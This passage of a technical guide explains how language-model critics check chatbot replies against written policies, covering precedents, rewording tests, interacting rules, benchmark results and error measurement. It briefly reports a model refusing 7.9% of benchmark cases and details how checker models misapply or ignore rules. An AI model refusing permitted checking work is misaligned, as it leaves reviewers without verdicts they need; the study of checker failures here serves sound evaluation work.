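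Jev's gain was much smaller in the wider test, where its overall accuracy rose from 48.4% to 53.6%. A checker that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. The gain was large again on Facebook's hate-speech policy, which has 41 categories. Jev's success at naming the violated category rose from 27.6% to 54.3%.

Precedents may work partly by letting a model copy the decision in a similar case. In one version of the Facebook test, Mazzoni and Failla removed the written policy and replaced the category names with arbitrary codes. Jev had no rules to read but still gave the right answer 52.5% of the time, about the same as with the policy and precedents together. Its choice was easier in this version, though, because only the codes in the retrieved cases were possible answers.

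In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared written instructions with examples. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models that read text and images either the platform's written policy or about 100 example posts. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the unsafe posts with either one. Of the posts it flagged, 55% were unsafe when it had the policy and 53% when it had the examples. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22.

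Only 2.7% of the random posts, or about 27, were unsafe, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. However, examples made Gemini 3.5 almost three times as expensive to run and slowed the open model Gemma 4 by a factor of about 6.5, largely because many of them contained images. Detailed instructions also gave more consistent gains across models, partly because the models flagged fewer posts.

Majumdar and colleagues got the best results when they used typical examples of each violation. Using the past violations most similar to the post under review worked much worse, because the models flagged too many posts. This seems to conflict with the Reddit results, where similar cases helped.

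A likely explanation is that the similar examples in the Bluesky study were all posts that the platform had moderated. The only safe examples came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, and probably looked nothing like the post under review. Ten similar examples that are all violations give a model good reason to reject the post. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved both violations and acceptable cases. When they ran Jev on most of the same Bluesky posts, with captions in place of the images, adding the five most similar cases raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. Retrieved precedents should therefore include similar drafts that passed.

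### What nobody has written down

Neumann and colleagues object that a community's rules are never fully written down. Moderators discuss difficult cases, members appeal, and the meaning of a rule changes as the community does. The same words can be friendly in one group and insulting in another. If a model takes over the decisions, volunteers lose the practice that keeps their judgement current, and a community may begin to word its rules for the model instead of its members. They also note that a model usually gives a moderation prompt lower priority than instructions from the company that built it, so the prompt's rules are less absolute than they look.

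The Bluesky study supports part of this argument, which is not itself an experimental result. The human annotators had to add their own decision rules for artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism because the official definitions weren't enough. Even after a trial round, two annotators disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts. They settled 21 by discussion, and a third person decided the other ten.

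Overall, the annotators agreed well on which posts were safe, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Majumdar and colleagues then looked at posts on which two models had reached different decisions, and two of the researchers independently chose the better decision. Their kappa was only 0.27. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because choosing between two decisions is a different task from labelling a post. Still, where the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, the researchers preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases. Someone has to decide what the rule means before anyone can call a critic wrong on such a post.

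Precedents partly address the objection. They can convey a distinction that moderators make in practice but have never put into words, and a community can add a case as soon as it decides it. That may be why precedents helped Jev even when it already had every written rule.

Precedents don't help with a case unlike any before it, and they can lead the model to apply an old rule after the rule has changed. If the blender shop extends its refund window from 30 days to 45, an old decision that rejected a promise of a refund on day 40 is now a misleading example. Precedents can also repeat past inconsistency or bias, as Mazzoni and Failla warn. Their precedents contained only the text and the decision. A court's ruling also gives reasons, which help later judges tell whether a new case is really similar, and a higher court can overturn it.

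Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators. That makes sense for contested cases in a community, where members need someone to appeal to. It is less persuasive for a shop's refund rule, which one manager can define and change. Both settings benefit from storing each precedent with its date, the version of the rule and a sentence explaining the decision, and from removing it when the rule changes.

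### A rewrite test

A useful test includes rewrites of the rule that should change the verdict as well as equivalent rewrites, because a critic that ignores the rule will pass a test made only of equivalent ones. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, check medical answers against written criteria. They then used another model to reverse the meaning of each criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts reversed for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, but that can hardly explain so many unchanged verdicts.

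The number of drafts determines how small an effect the test can find. Weng and colleagues give this formula for an 80% chance of detecting an excess flip rate δ when the noise rate is p:

n ≥ (1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √((p + δ)(1 − p − δ)))² ÷ δ²

With 5% noise, detecting an excess of 10 percentage points takes about 53 drafts, detecting 5 points takes about 185, and detecting 3 points takes 477.

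The blender shop could run the test as follows:

1. Collect about 200 past replies, including clear violations, clearly acceptable replies and borderline ones. Have two people label them separately, and mark a reply as borderline if they disagree.
2. Run the critic three times on every reply with the current rule. This gives three pairs of verdicts per reply, or 600 pairs. If the verdicts differ in 24 pairs, the noise rate is 4%.
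3. Write three equivalent versions of the rule. Rearrange the sentences in one, use synonyms in another and move the exception in the third. Ask two people who didn't write them to check the force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold, and discard any version that changes one of these.
4. Run each version once and compare it with the first run of the original. A majority of the three runs is steadier than a single run, so comparing against the majority would hide some of the effect. If 18 of the 200 verdicts change, the flip rate is 9% and the excess is 5 points.
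5. Change the meaning on purpose. Extend the window from 30 days to 45, for example, and check that promises on orders between those ages now pass while those on older orders still fail. Then reverse the rule so that it requires a promise, and check that the clear verdicts reverse.
6. Read every clear reply whose verdict changed under an equivalent version. If the critic's explanations point to different readings of the same phrase, define that phrase or add an example to the rule. If they don't, try another model.
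7. Count unreadable answers separately. Record the model version, the date and the exact prompt, and repeat the test whenever the model or the rule changes.

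## Applying many rules together: exceptions, conditions and conflicts

A critic can read each rule correctly on its own and still return the wrong verdict, because one rule may lift, tighten or contradict another. Real policies also contain many more rules than the blender shop's first prompt, and the critic can misapply any of them.

### From single verdicts to a set

Suppose a policy P contains K rules:

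P = {r₁, r₂, …, r_K}

The critic reads the policy and a draft, and returns V, the set of rules that the draft violates. If V is empty, the draft passes. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the task this way for checks on chatbot conversations. A list of 16 rules allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different answers, so a critic is unlikely to get the whole set right by luck.

If the rules are independent, the critic can decide each one separately and collect the results. An **exception rule**, which lifts another rule in stated circumstances, makes this impossible. So does a **conditional rule**, which adds a requirement only in stated circumstances. Suppose the blender shop now has five rules:

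> 1. Do not promise a refund on an order more than 30 days old.
> 2. If the customer reports a damaged product, apologise.
> 3. Do not ask for a full card number or a password.
> 4. Rule 1 does not apply if the order record shows that staff approved the refund. In that case, the reply must state the approved amount.
> 5. If the customer reports an injury, an apology is not enough for rule 2. The reply must also tell the customer to stop using the product.

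A customer writes that the jug of a blender has cracked and cut the customer's hand. The order is 42 days old, and the record shows that staff approved a refund of £60. The chatbot drafts this reply:

> I'm so sorry about the jug and about your hand. Your refund of £60 is on its way and usually takes three to five working days to reach your card.

| Rule | Verdict if read alone | Verdict with all five rules |
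|---|---|---|
| 1 | violated, since the order is too old | not violated, since rule 4 lifts it |
| 2 | not violated, since the reply apologises | violated, since rule 5 requires a warning |
| 3 | not violated | not violated |
| 4 | cannot be judged alone | not violated, since the reply states the amount |
| 5 | cannot be judged alone | counts only through rule 2 |

The correct answer is {2}. A critic that read each rule alone would return {1}, missing one violation and raising one false alarm. Software that looks only for the word "violated" would reject the draft either way, so nobody would notice the mistake. But if the chatbot had to rewrite the reply based on that answer, it would withdraw a refund the customer was entitled to and still not mention the danger.

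The same policy can be written as logic:

- Rule 1 is violated if the reply promises a refund AND the order is over 30 days old AND the record shows no approval.
- Rule 2 is violated if the customer reports damage AND (the reply has no apology OR (the customer reports an injury AND the reply has no warning)).
- Rule 4 is violated if the reply promises a refund AND the order is over 30 days old AND the record shows approval AND the reply omits the amount.

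When the policy is written this way, the critic only has to answer small factual questions, such as whether the customer reports an injury, and code can do the rest.

### When two rules conflict

In the five-rule policy, rules 4 and 5 state which rule they change and how. Problems arise when two rules conflict and the policy doesn't specify which takes priority. Suppose the shop adds a rule to answer every question a customer asks about an order, and another that forbids revealing details of an order someone else placed. A customer then asks whether the blender her brother ordered for her has left the warehouse. Answering breaks the privacy rule and declining breaks the other, so a critic that applies both will reject every possible reply. If the critic chooses which rule takes priority, it is making policy, and it may choose differently next time.

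The simplest remedy is to state in the rules that the privacy rule takes priority. The critic then doesn't have to choose between the two rules, but this works only for conflicts that someone has foreseen.

A general principle covers more cases. When two rules conflict, lawyers often apply the more specific one. Here that is the privacy rule, because it covers only some of the orders that the other rule covers. The principle fails when each rule also covers cases that the other doesn't. If the shop has one rule for gifts and another for orders above £500, neither is more specific for an expensive gift.

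When two rules conflict, one option is to apply the stricter one. This is easy when both limit the same thing, such as refund windows of 14 and 30 days. It's harder when one rule requires an answer and the other requires silence, because neither is clearly stricter. Applying the stricter rule also means rejecting more replies, so it suits a shop that worries more about sending a bad reply than about sending none.

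Referring an unforeseen conflict to a person is the safest choice, though it causes a delay. The person's decision should then go into the policy as a written priority, or the same conflict will need to be referred again.

Often the best solution is to rewrite one of the rules. If the shop has to answer only questions about the customer's own orders, the conflict disappears. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a similar approach in a system that turns coding agents' past mistakes into rules. When two rules prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action, the system keeps them separate or narrows the conditions under which each applies. It merges a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule covers the same cases without forbidding other legitimate actions, and it keeps the specific rule's exceptions. Somebody still has to find the conflicts, but models are good at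 that, judging by the tests in which Handschuh and colleagues had them review rule lists.

Models are much less reliable at working out how rules relate when the policy doesn't state it. *RuleSafe-VL* breaks the moderation policies of platforms such as YouTube and Reddit into 93 small rules with 92 relations between them. One rule may override another, as an exception does. A rule may also act as a gate, so that a ban on violent images applies only to posts that celebrate the violence. Other rules shift another rule's threshold or are independent of it.

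Ten models received policy statements with their component rules and had to name the relations between the rules. The best scored 64.8 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each type of relation, and some of the safety models scored below 7. The models had no post to judge, so the difficulty was in reading the policy. If a policy includes a line such as "rule 4 lifts rule 1", the critic doesn't have to work out that relation.

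### How often models find exactly the right rules

SafePyramid, published in June 2026 by a group at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, measures how well models apply interacting rules. It contains 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, averaging about 13 turns, in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules.

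At level 0, the rules are independent. About half of them concern something the conversation settles, and the rest are distractors on a related topic. Level 1 keeps these rules and adds exceptions and conditional rules. Level 2 expresses the same kinds of rule in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory framework, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud. One framework has a status called "Contested Standing", which a conversation enters when the user claims an exemption the chatbot hasn't verified.

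In one conversation, a user wants to store voice recordings from a smart-home device without asking for consent each time. The chatbot suggests fields for the database, which violates rule 3 of the level 0 policy. At level 1, rule 20 lifts rule 3 if the user says that a superior is behind the request, as this user does, but the chatbot must then warn that such claims need independent legal verification. The answer key counts rule 20 as violated. A careful reader might disagree, because the chatbot said before going ahead that claims of authority need verification. The exception is also somewhat artificial, since few real companies would relax a privacy rule because a superior wanted it.

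The group tested ten general-purpose models at their highest reasoning settings and some models built to check policies. Its strictest measure is exact match, the share of cases in which a model identifies all the violated rules and no others.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Violated rules per case | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5, exact match | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
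| Claude Opus 4.7, exact match | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, exact match | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, rule disagreement | 10.3% | 15.3% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, rule disagreement | 9.4% | 20.9% | 36.8% |

Zhang, He and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first on a broader matching score, although Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches at levels 0 and 2. GPT-5.5 refused to answer 7.9% of the cases, which the scores exclude. A live system would have to treat each refusal as a failed check.

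Exact match is a harsh measure when a case has five to seven violated rules, because a model that finds six of seven gets the same score as one that finds none. The group therefore also counts near misses. At its 80% threshold, a model succeeds on a case with five to nine violated rules if it misses at most one rule and raises at most one false alarm. By that standard, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84.8%, 74.6% and 44.5% of cases at the three levels. The broader matching score averages the success rates at four thresholds, from 70% to exact match.

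The disagreement rate in the table counts individual mistakes:

rule disagreement = (missed rules + false alarms) ÷ (rules in the model's answer, the key or both)

The sums run over all cases. Rules that the model and the key both leave out don't count, so a rate of 10.3% does not mean the model misjudged a tenth of the rules. If misses and false alarms were about equally common, GPT-5.5 made roughly 0.6, 1.0 and 2.5 mistakes per case at the three levels, or about 4%, 4% and 7.5% of the rules it had to judge.

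By these estimates, longer lists may explain most of GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3% between levels 0 and 1. A critic that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right for 52% of 16-rule policies and 31% of 29-rule policies. The exceptions still do harm, but the many added rules that plainly don't apply probably hide some of it by lowering the average error. Claude Opus 4.7's estimated error per rule rose from 3.4% to 5.1% between the same levels. At level 2, the invented framework roughly doubled GPT-5.5's error per rule, so length can't be the main cause of the drop there.

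The accuracy of the answer key also limits how high a model can score. One language model wrote each policy, and three others voted on the correct verdicts. Human experts checked a sample and agreed with the votes more than 90% of the time. If even 2% of the verdicts were wrong, and the errors were independent, only about 56% of 29-rule policies would have a fully correct key. The study also has no human baseline, so we don't know how often a trained reviewer would match the key exactly.

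Developers have released stronger models since then, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published SafePyramid scores for the newer models.

Exact-match scores depend on the mix of cases. In the data that Feng and colleagues built from records of agents at work, half the examples violate no rules, so a checker that always returned an empty set would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, and only 44% of the rules it named had been violated. The group's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on similar examples, scored 77.1% overall and 77.2% on policies with 51 to 100 rules. Long policies therefore don't necessarily make a checker trained for the task less accurate, although the examples with long policies may have been easier in other ways.

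### Where GPT-5.5 went wrong

At level 0, distractors caused few of the errors. For most models, over 90% came from rules that were relevant to the conversation. SafePyramid examined a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on these rules and found that 54% came from matching words in the conversation to words in the rule without checking what the rule covered. One rule forbade the chatbot from suggesting that an AI system could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it had written. The chatbot had said that some people might argue for giving the AI credit, but that most academic guidelines don't allow it. GPT-5.5 returned "violated", though the chatbot had mentioned the view only to reject it.

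In 58% of the sampled cases where a distractor misled GPT-5.5, the model had ignored a qualifier. For example, it wrongly applied a rule against giving exact deletion deadlines for biometric data to the advice to delete the data "after the event, perhaps", which gives no exact deadline.

Exceptions were the main source of error for most models at level 1. GPT-5.5's most common mistake with exceptions, 43% of the sample, was to apply one whose conditions were not met. In one case, the exception was for users who asked exclusively about balancing religious freedom against child welfare. The user asked about that in one turn, but asked for moderation steps and detailed criteria in others. GPT-5.5 considered only the matching turn, applied the exception, and then found that the chatbot had broken the exception's requirement.

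Applying an exception too readily can therefore hide a violation, by lifting a rule that should apply, or cause a false alarm, by imposing a substitute requirement that shouldn't. The blender shop's rule 4 carries both risks unless code uses the order record to determine whether the exception applies. If an exception's condition needs interpretation, the prompt can include a separate question about it before the question about the base rule. Where an exception appears in the text can also affect the verdict, as the rewording tests showed.

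A conditional rule changes what another rule requires, and any breach counts against that other rule. GPT-5.5 usually applied this correctly at level 1, but at level 2 it often listed the conditional rules themselves as violated. The rate of these false alarms rose from 2% to 26% per case. In the group's example, a conversation about armed guards at solar farms, the model correctly listed the base rule but also listed two conditional rules attached to it. Those extra entries prevent an exact match but would not change a decision to reject the draft. They matter more if a chatbot has to correct the reply or if staff count how often each rule is broken.

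A small model may hardly use the rules. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested LPG-4B, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, on 182 cases that it had flagged as unsafe. Deleting the violated rule and leaving only irrelevant ones changed the verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of cases. Replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct changed the verdict in only 7.1%. Yet with the full list, the model cited the right rule 91% to 95% of the time, so a correct citation is poor evidence that the rule decided the verdict. Such a model would probably also ignore exceptions, since an exception permits what another rule forbids.

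### Where more thinking helped

Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly where rules interact. Raising its reasoning effort from low to very high barely changed its matching score at level 0, but added 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2. Rule disagreement fell by 3.9 points at level 1 and 15.7 at level 2. A team whose rules are independent can probably save money by using the low setting.

SafePyramid also tested models inside Codex and Claude Code, programs that let a model use tools, work through a task in several steps, and check its own results. Neither program was tuned for safety work. On a subset of 900 cases, Codex raised GPT-5.4's average matching score from 56.0% to 58.0%, and Claude Code raised it to 57.9%.

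Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from Claude Code. Its average rose from 55.2% to 60.4%, and its rule disagreement fell from 23.5% to 17.4%. Its matching score rose by 1.3 points at level 0, 9.4 at level 1 and 7.2 at level 2. Its exact matches rose by only 2.4 points on average, so the tools mostly turned bad answers into nearly correct ones. The improvement may not justify the delay in a live chat, but it could be worthwhile for an overnight review of past conversations.

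### One call for all the rules or one for each

A critic can check the whole list in one call or take one rule at a time. With separate calls, the verdict on one rule can't influence the verdict on another, but the draft has to go to the model again for every rule. The SafePyramid results suggest that splitting transforms weaker critics and barely changes strong ones, though the averages hide a good deal. These are the matching scores:

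| Model and method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule per call | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule per call | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the whole-policy method because the researchers organised the relevant parts of the policy in advance for the single-rule calls. In those calls, the model did not have to search some 30 rules for the exceptions and conditions that affected the rule it was checking.

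Level 0 has no exceptions or conditional rules to organise, so its results best show the effect of splitting alone. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gained 8.5 points there, while GPT-5.5 lost 6.2. Both models gained at level 1, and much of that gain probably came from the organising. Policy writers can do this organising once, by recording which exceptions and conditions belong to which rule. For the blender shop, rules 1 and 4 would go into one call, rules 2 and 5 into another, and rule 3 into a third. The study did not test such groups or a full policy organised the same way.

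One reason to check rules separately is the **halo effect**, in which a general impression influences judgements that should be independent. Psychologists first described it in people rating other people. A critic that has just found a reply rude might read an ambiguous sentence in it as a promise.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in models that scored Portuguese essays on five skills. Halo was measured as the average correlation that remains between the five scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness. When six cheap models scored each skill in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. This test was exploratory, and less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate scores. Human raters also show halo, and when models and trained human raters scored the same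 English essays, Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models had more of it.

A critic should give the same verdict on a rule whatever other rules share the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the name "rubric interference" for failures of this condition, which it writes as:

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r] for all lists R and R′ that contain r

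Here M is the judging model, c is the conversation, and M(c, R)[r] is the model's verdict on rule r when given the whole list R. Halo is one possible cause of interference. Another is that the model attends less to some parts of a long list.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The researchers used two small open models to judge answers to medical and scientific questions. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority view of three stronger models. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient when it had the whole list, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts. A rule-checking critic with the same tendency would miss more violations. The larger judge, gpt-oss-20b, changed much less.

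Evidence from other models suggests the opposite. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judging models, compared separate calls with a single joint call, using twelve judges and five criteria, including truthfulness and relevance. When the judges had to explain their verdicts, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower on macro-F1 than a joint call. Without explanations, the difference was only 0.2 points. Asking for explanations raised the average for joint calls by 1.4 points, but much of that gain came from three judges that had often failed to return a valid verdict. Six of the other nine did worse with explanations.

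*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found little difference between the two methods. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labelled texts, giving 27 comparisons. The two methods were within five points of each other in 16 comparisons, and another seven were inconclusive. A single call was clearly better in two, both on learners' essays, and clearly worse in the other two.

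*PRIMEAPE* used only five criteria, and Rao and Callison-Burch averaged about five per text, so neither tested a long policy with many exceptions. Their results are a reasonable guide for a short list of independent rules. SafePyramid is more relevant to a longer policy with exceptions, and it supports giving the critic each rule together with everything that modifies it.

Checking each criterion in a separate call raises the cost by less than it raises the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests but paid only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the money went on output, including reasoning, and a model has to produce some output for every criterion under either method. Discounts for repeated prompt text also helped, except with Gemini. The cost gap tended to widen with more criteria, so splitting a policy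 of 30 rules would probably raise the cost by more than it did here.

Reordering the prompt could reduce that cost. In their separate calls, Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text under review, so the discount hardly ever applied to the repeated text. Putting the text first and the criterion last should let the provider reuse more of the prompt, though they did not try this.

Checking all the rules in a single call also means that a failed request can lose several verdicts at once. Five of DeepSeek's whole-list requests failed, losing 24 verdicts in total. Nine of its separate requests failed, losing one verdict each. Under either method, the software should check that it has a verdict for every rule before it passes a draft.

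A checker can also split the rules themselves into smaller questions. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) replaced each of 16 regulations on images with neutral factual checks, such as whether an object is present or how two objects are related. When a model judged whole regulations, it reported violations in 12.1% of its checks on unrelated images. With the smaller checks, the rate fell to 2.0%, although it rose slightly for one regulation. The system also judged a structured description of the image instead of the image itself, so the smaller questions may not account for the whole drop. The approach fits the blender shop well, since its policy already splits into such questions when written as logic.

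For an existing list, a small trial like the rewrite test can settle whether to check all the rules in one call or split them into groups. The shop can run the critic on the same drafts with the full list and with each group of related rules, compare the verdicts, and subtract the differences that also appear when identical calls are repeated. If little difference remains, the rules are not interfering much and one call is enough. Otherwise, people need to label the drafts on which the two methods disagree to see which method is right more often. Even if the rules don't interfere, false rejections accumulate as the list grows.

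## Measuring the critic's errors

Measuring how often a critic is wrong requires comparing its verdicts with the correct answers on a set of test drafts. How much trust a rejection deserves depends on both the critic's error rate and how often drafts break the rule.

### What 670 rejections contain

Suppose the blender shop's chatbot writes 10,000 replies a month and 2% of them break a rule. This 2% is the **base rate**, the share of drafts that really break a rule. The critic catches 90% of the violating replies and falsely rejects 5% of the rest.

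| | Critic passes | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply breaks a rule** | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **Reply breaks no rule** | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 rejections, or 27%, are right. Sound replies outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1, so wrong rejections outnumber right ones even though the critic catches most violations and rejects few of the sound replies. If 20% of replies broke a rule, the same critic would be right in 82% of its rejections. On a test set with equal numbers of sound and violating replies, it would be right in 95%, so that figure is a poor guide to what the shop's staff will see.

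As violations get rarer, false detections make up a larger share of everything the model flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often its users see forbidden content. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false. The team therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false detections, while still catching a minimum share of violations.

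Overall accuracy is also misleading here. The shop's critic gives the right verdict on 94.9% of replies, but a critic that passed everything would score 98%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the catch rate and the share of sound drafts passed. By this measure, the shop's critic scores 92.5% and the one that passes everything scores 50%, whatever the base rate.

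A single score still hides the trade-off between the two errors. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which broke a policy. One judge missed 20 violations and falsely rejected 133 responses. The other missed 36 and falsely rejected 69. The first judge had higher balanced accuracy but lower plain accuracy. It made four extra false rejections for each extra violation it caught. At the shop's base rate of 2%, the same error rates would mean about 18 extra false rejections per extra violation caught. Which judge is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

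### Building the test set

The shop can measure its critic as follows:

1. Draw real replies at random from recent traffic, and keep everything the critic would see, such as the customer's message and the order record.
2. Have two people label every reply separately against every rule, without seeing the critic's verdict.
3. Add seeded violations of the rules that real replies rarely break, along with clean controls that closely resemble them.
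4. Before anyone starts adjusting the prompt, set part of the collection aside as a test set. Use the rest to improve the wording.
5. Run the critic on the test set. Report the miss rate and the false rejection rate for each rule and for the list as a whole.
6. Repeat the test after any change of model or wording.

The first step yields few violations. At a base rate of 2%, the shop has to label about 3,000 random replies to find 60 violations, spread over all the rules. Labelling only the replies the critic rejects doesn't help, because that leaves out the violations it missed. Adding a small sample of passed replies helps only a little. If the shop checks 300 passed replies and finds no violations, up to 1% of all passed replies could still break a rule. That would be 93 missed violations on top of the 180 caught, so the miss rate could be as high as 34%.

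Pinterest uses a risk score to sample riskier posts more often, then weights each post to correct for its chance of selection. In three policy areas, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample without biasing the estimates. The shop could do the same with a simple score, such as whether a reply mentions money, but it would have to apply the weights to the error rates too.

Seeded violations are quicker to collect than real ones, but they may be easier or harder to spot, so it is best to report the two separately. Mahmud's hardware code allows this because it contains both synthetic and real defects. Someone also needs to check the clean controls for violations, since even Ozaki's corrected manuscript contained one.

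Each rule needs its own error rate because an average across rules can hide a useless check. *MARQ* (2026) describes a tool that guides a language model in checking engineering requirements against quality criteria. In one comparison with the same kind of model working without the tool, the median false-alarm rate fell from 83% to zero for checking whether a requirement was necessary, but rose from zero to 100% for checking whether it was "conforming". In many runs, the tool therefore wrongly flagged every requirement that met the "conforming" criterion.

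A long rule list is another reason to score each rule separately. If each of 30 rules has a 1% chance of a false rejection and the errors are independent, a critic that overlooks the one rule a draft breaks will still reject the draft about a quarter of the time because of some other rule. The overall miss rate then understates how often the critic overlooks the broken rule. A violating draft should count as a correct detection for a rule only if the critic names that rule.

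The test set shouldn't be used while editing the prompt, because some wordings score well by luck. If the shop tries 20 prompts on the same replies and keeps the best, the winning score will probably be too high. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) offers a correction for a similar choice among release tests for AI models, widening the margin of error to allow for every option on a shortlist fixed in advance. It is simpler to score the final choice on a fresh test set.

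### How little a perfect score proves

Suppose the critic catches all 60 violating replies in a test. Its true miss rate could still be about 5%. If the miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n drafts is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the **rule of three**, which here gives 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. A critic with that miss rate would miss nothing on the test about one time in 20. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 violating replies with no misses.

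The rule assumes that the drafts are independent, so 60 rewordings of the same refund promise provide much less evidence than 60 different replies. It also applies to each written rule separately. With 30 written rules, ruling out a miss rate above 5% on every one takes 1,800 violations, and few shops will have that many. It makes sense to start with the rules whose violation would do the most harm and to report wide margins of error for the others.

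The margins of error are also wide when the critic makes some mistakes. Suppose the shop's first test has 60 violating replies and 200 sound ones, and the critic misses 6 violations and falsely rejects 10 sound replies. The measured error rates are 10% and 5%, but the 95% intervals are about 5% to 20% for misses and 3% to 9% for false rejections.

### Recovering the true violation rate

The shop may also want to know how many of its chatbot's replies really break a rule. The critic rejects 6.7% of them, which is more than three times the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for use with medical screening tests. It uses four quantities:

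- π is the true violation rate.
- p is the share of drafts that the critic rejects.
- s is the share of violating drafts that it rejects.
- c is the share of sound drafts that it passes.

The critic's rejections consist of caught violations and false rejections:

p = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives:

p = (s + c − 1)π + (1 − c)

π = (p + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%. The formula gives the violation rate but doesn't show which replies are violations.

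Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this correction stays valid when violations are more common in the labelled set than in live traffic, provided the critic's error rates are the same in both. The shop can therefore use a test set with many violations.

The estimate is only as accurate as the measured error rates. If the measured false rejection rate had been 4% instead of 5%, the formula would have given 3.1% instead of 2%. At 6% it would have given 0.8%, and at 7% a negative number. An error in the catch rate matters much less here. Changing it from 90% to 85% raises the estimate only from 2% to 2.1%.

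Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance, where n is the number of drafts the critic judged, m₀ is the number of labelled sound drafts and m₁ is the number of labelled violating drafts:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + π²s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

With the shop's 200 sound and 60 violating replies, the 95% interval around 2% runs from zero to about 5.5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having so few sound replies. With 2,000 of them, the interval narrows to between 0.7% and 3.3%. Lee and colleagues' formula for dividing up the labels suggests using about ten sound replies for every violating one to narrow this interval. Measuring the miss rate requires a larger share of violating replies, so labelling time has to be split between the two aims.

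If the shop labels 2,000 random replies anyway, it can count the violations directly and get 2% plus or minus 0.6 points, which is more precise than the correction. But with the correction, the shop can reuse the same labels every month, as long as the critic's error rates stay the same.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour another method, prediction-powered inference. It takes the critic's rejection rate on all drafts and subtracts the critic's average error on a random labelled sample. If the critic rejects 6.7% of the sample and people find violations in 2%, the method subtracts 4.7 points from the rejection rate on all drafts. Chen and colleagues proved that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. But the labelled sample must have the same base rate as the live drafts, so the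 shop can't add seeded violations to it. A tuned version gives the critic less weight when its verdicts are poor. For the shop, the tuned version's margin of error would be only slightly narrower than that of direct counting.

#### When the critic is weak

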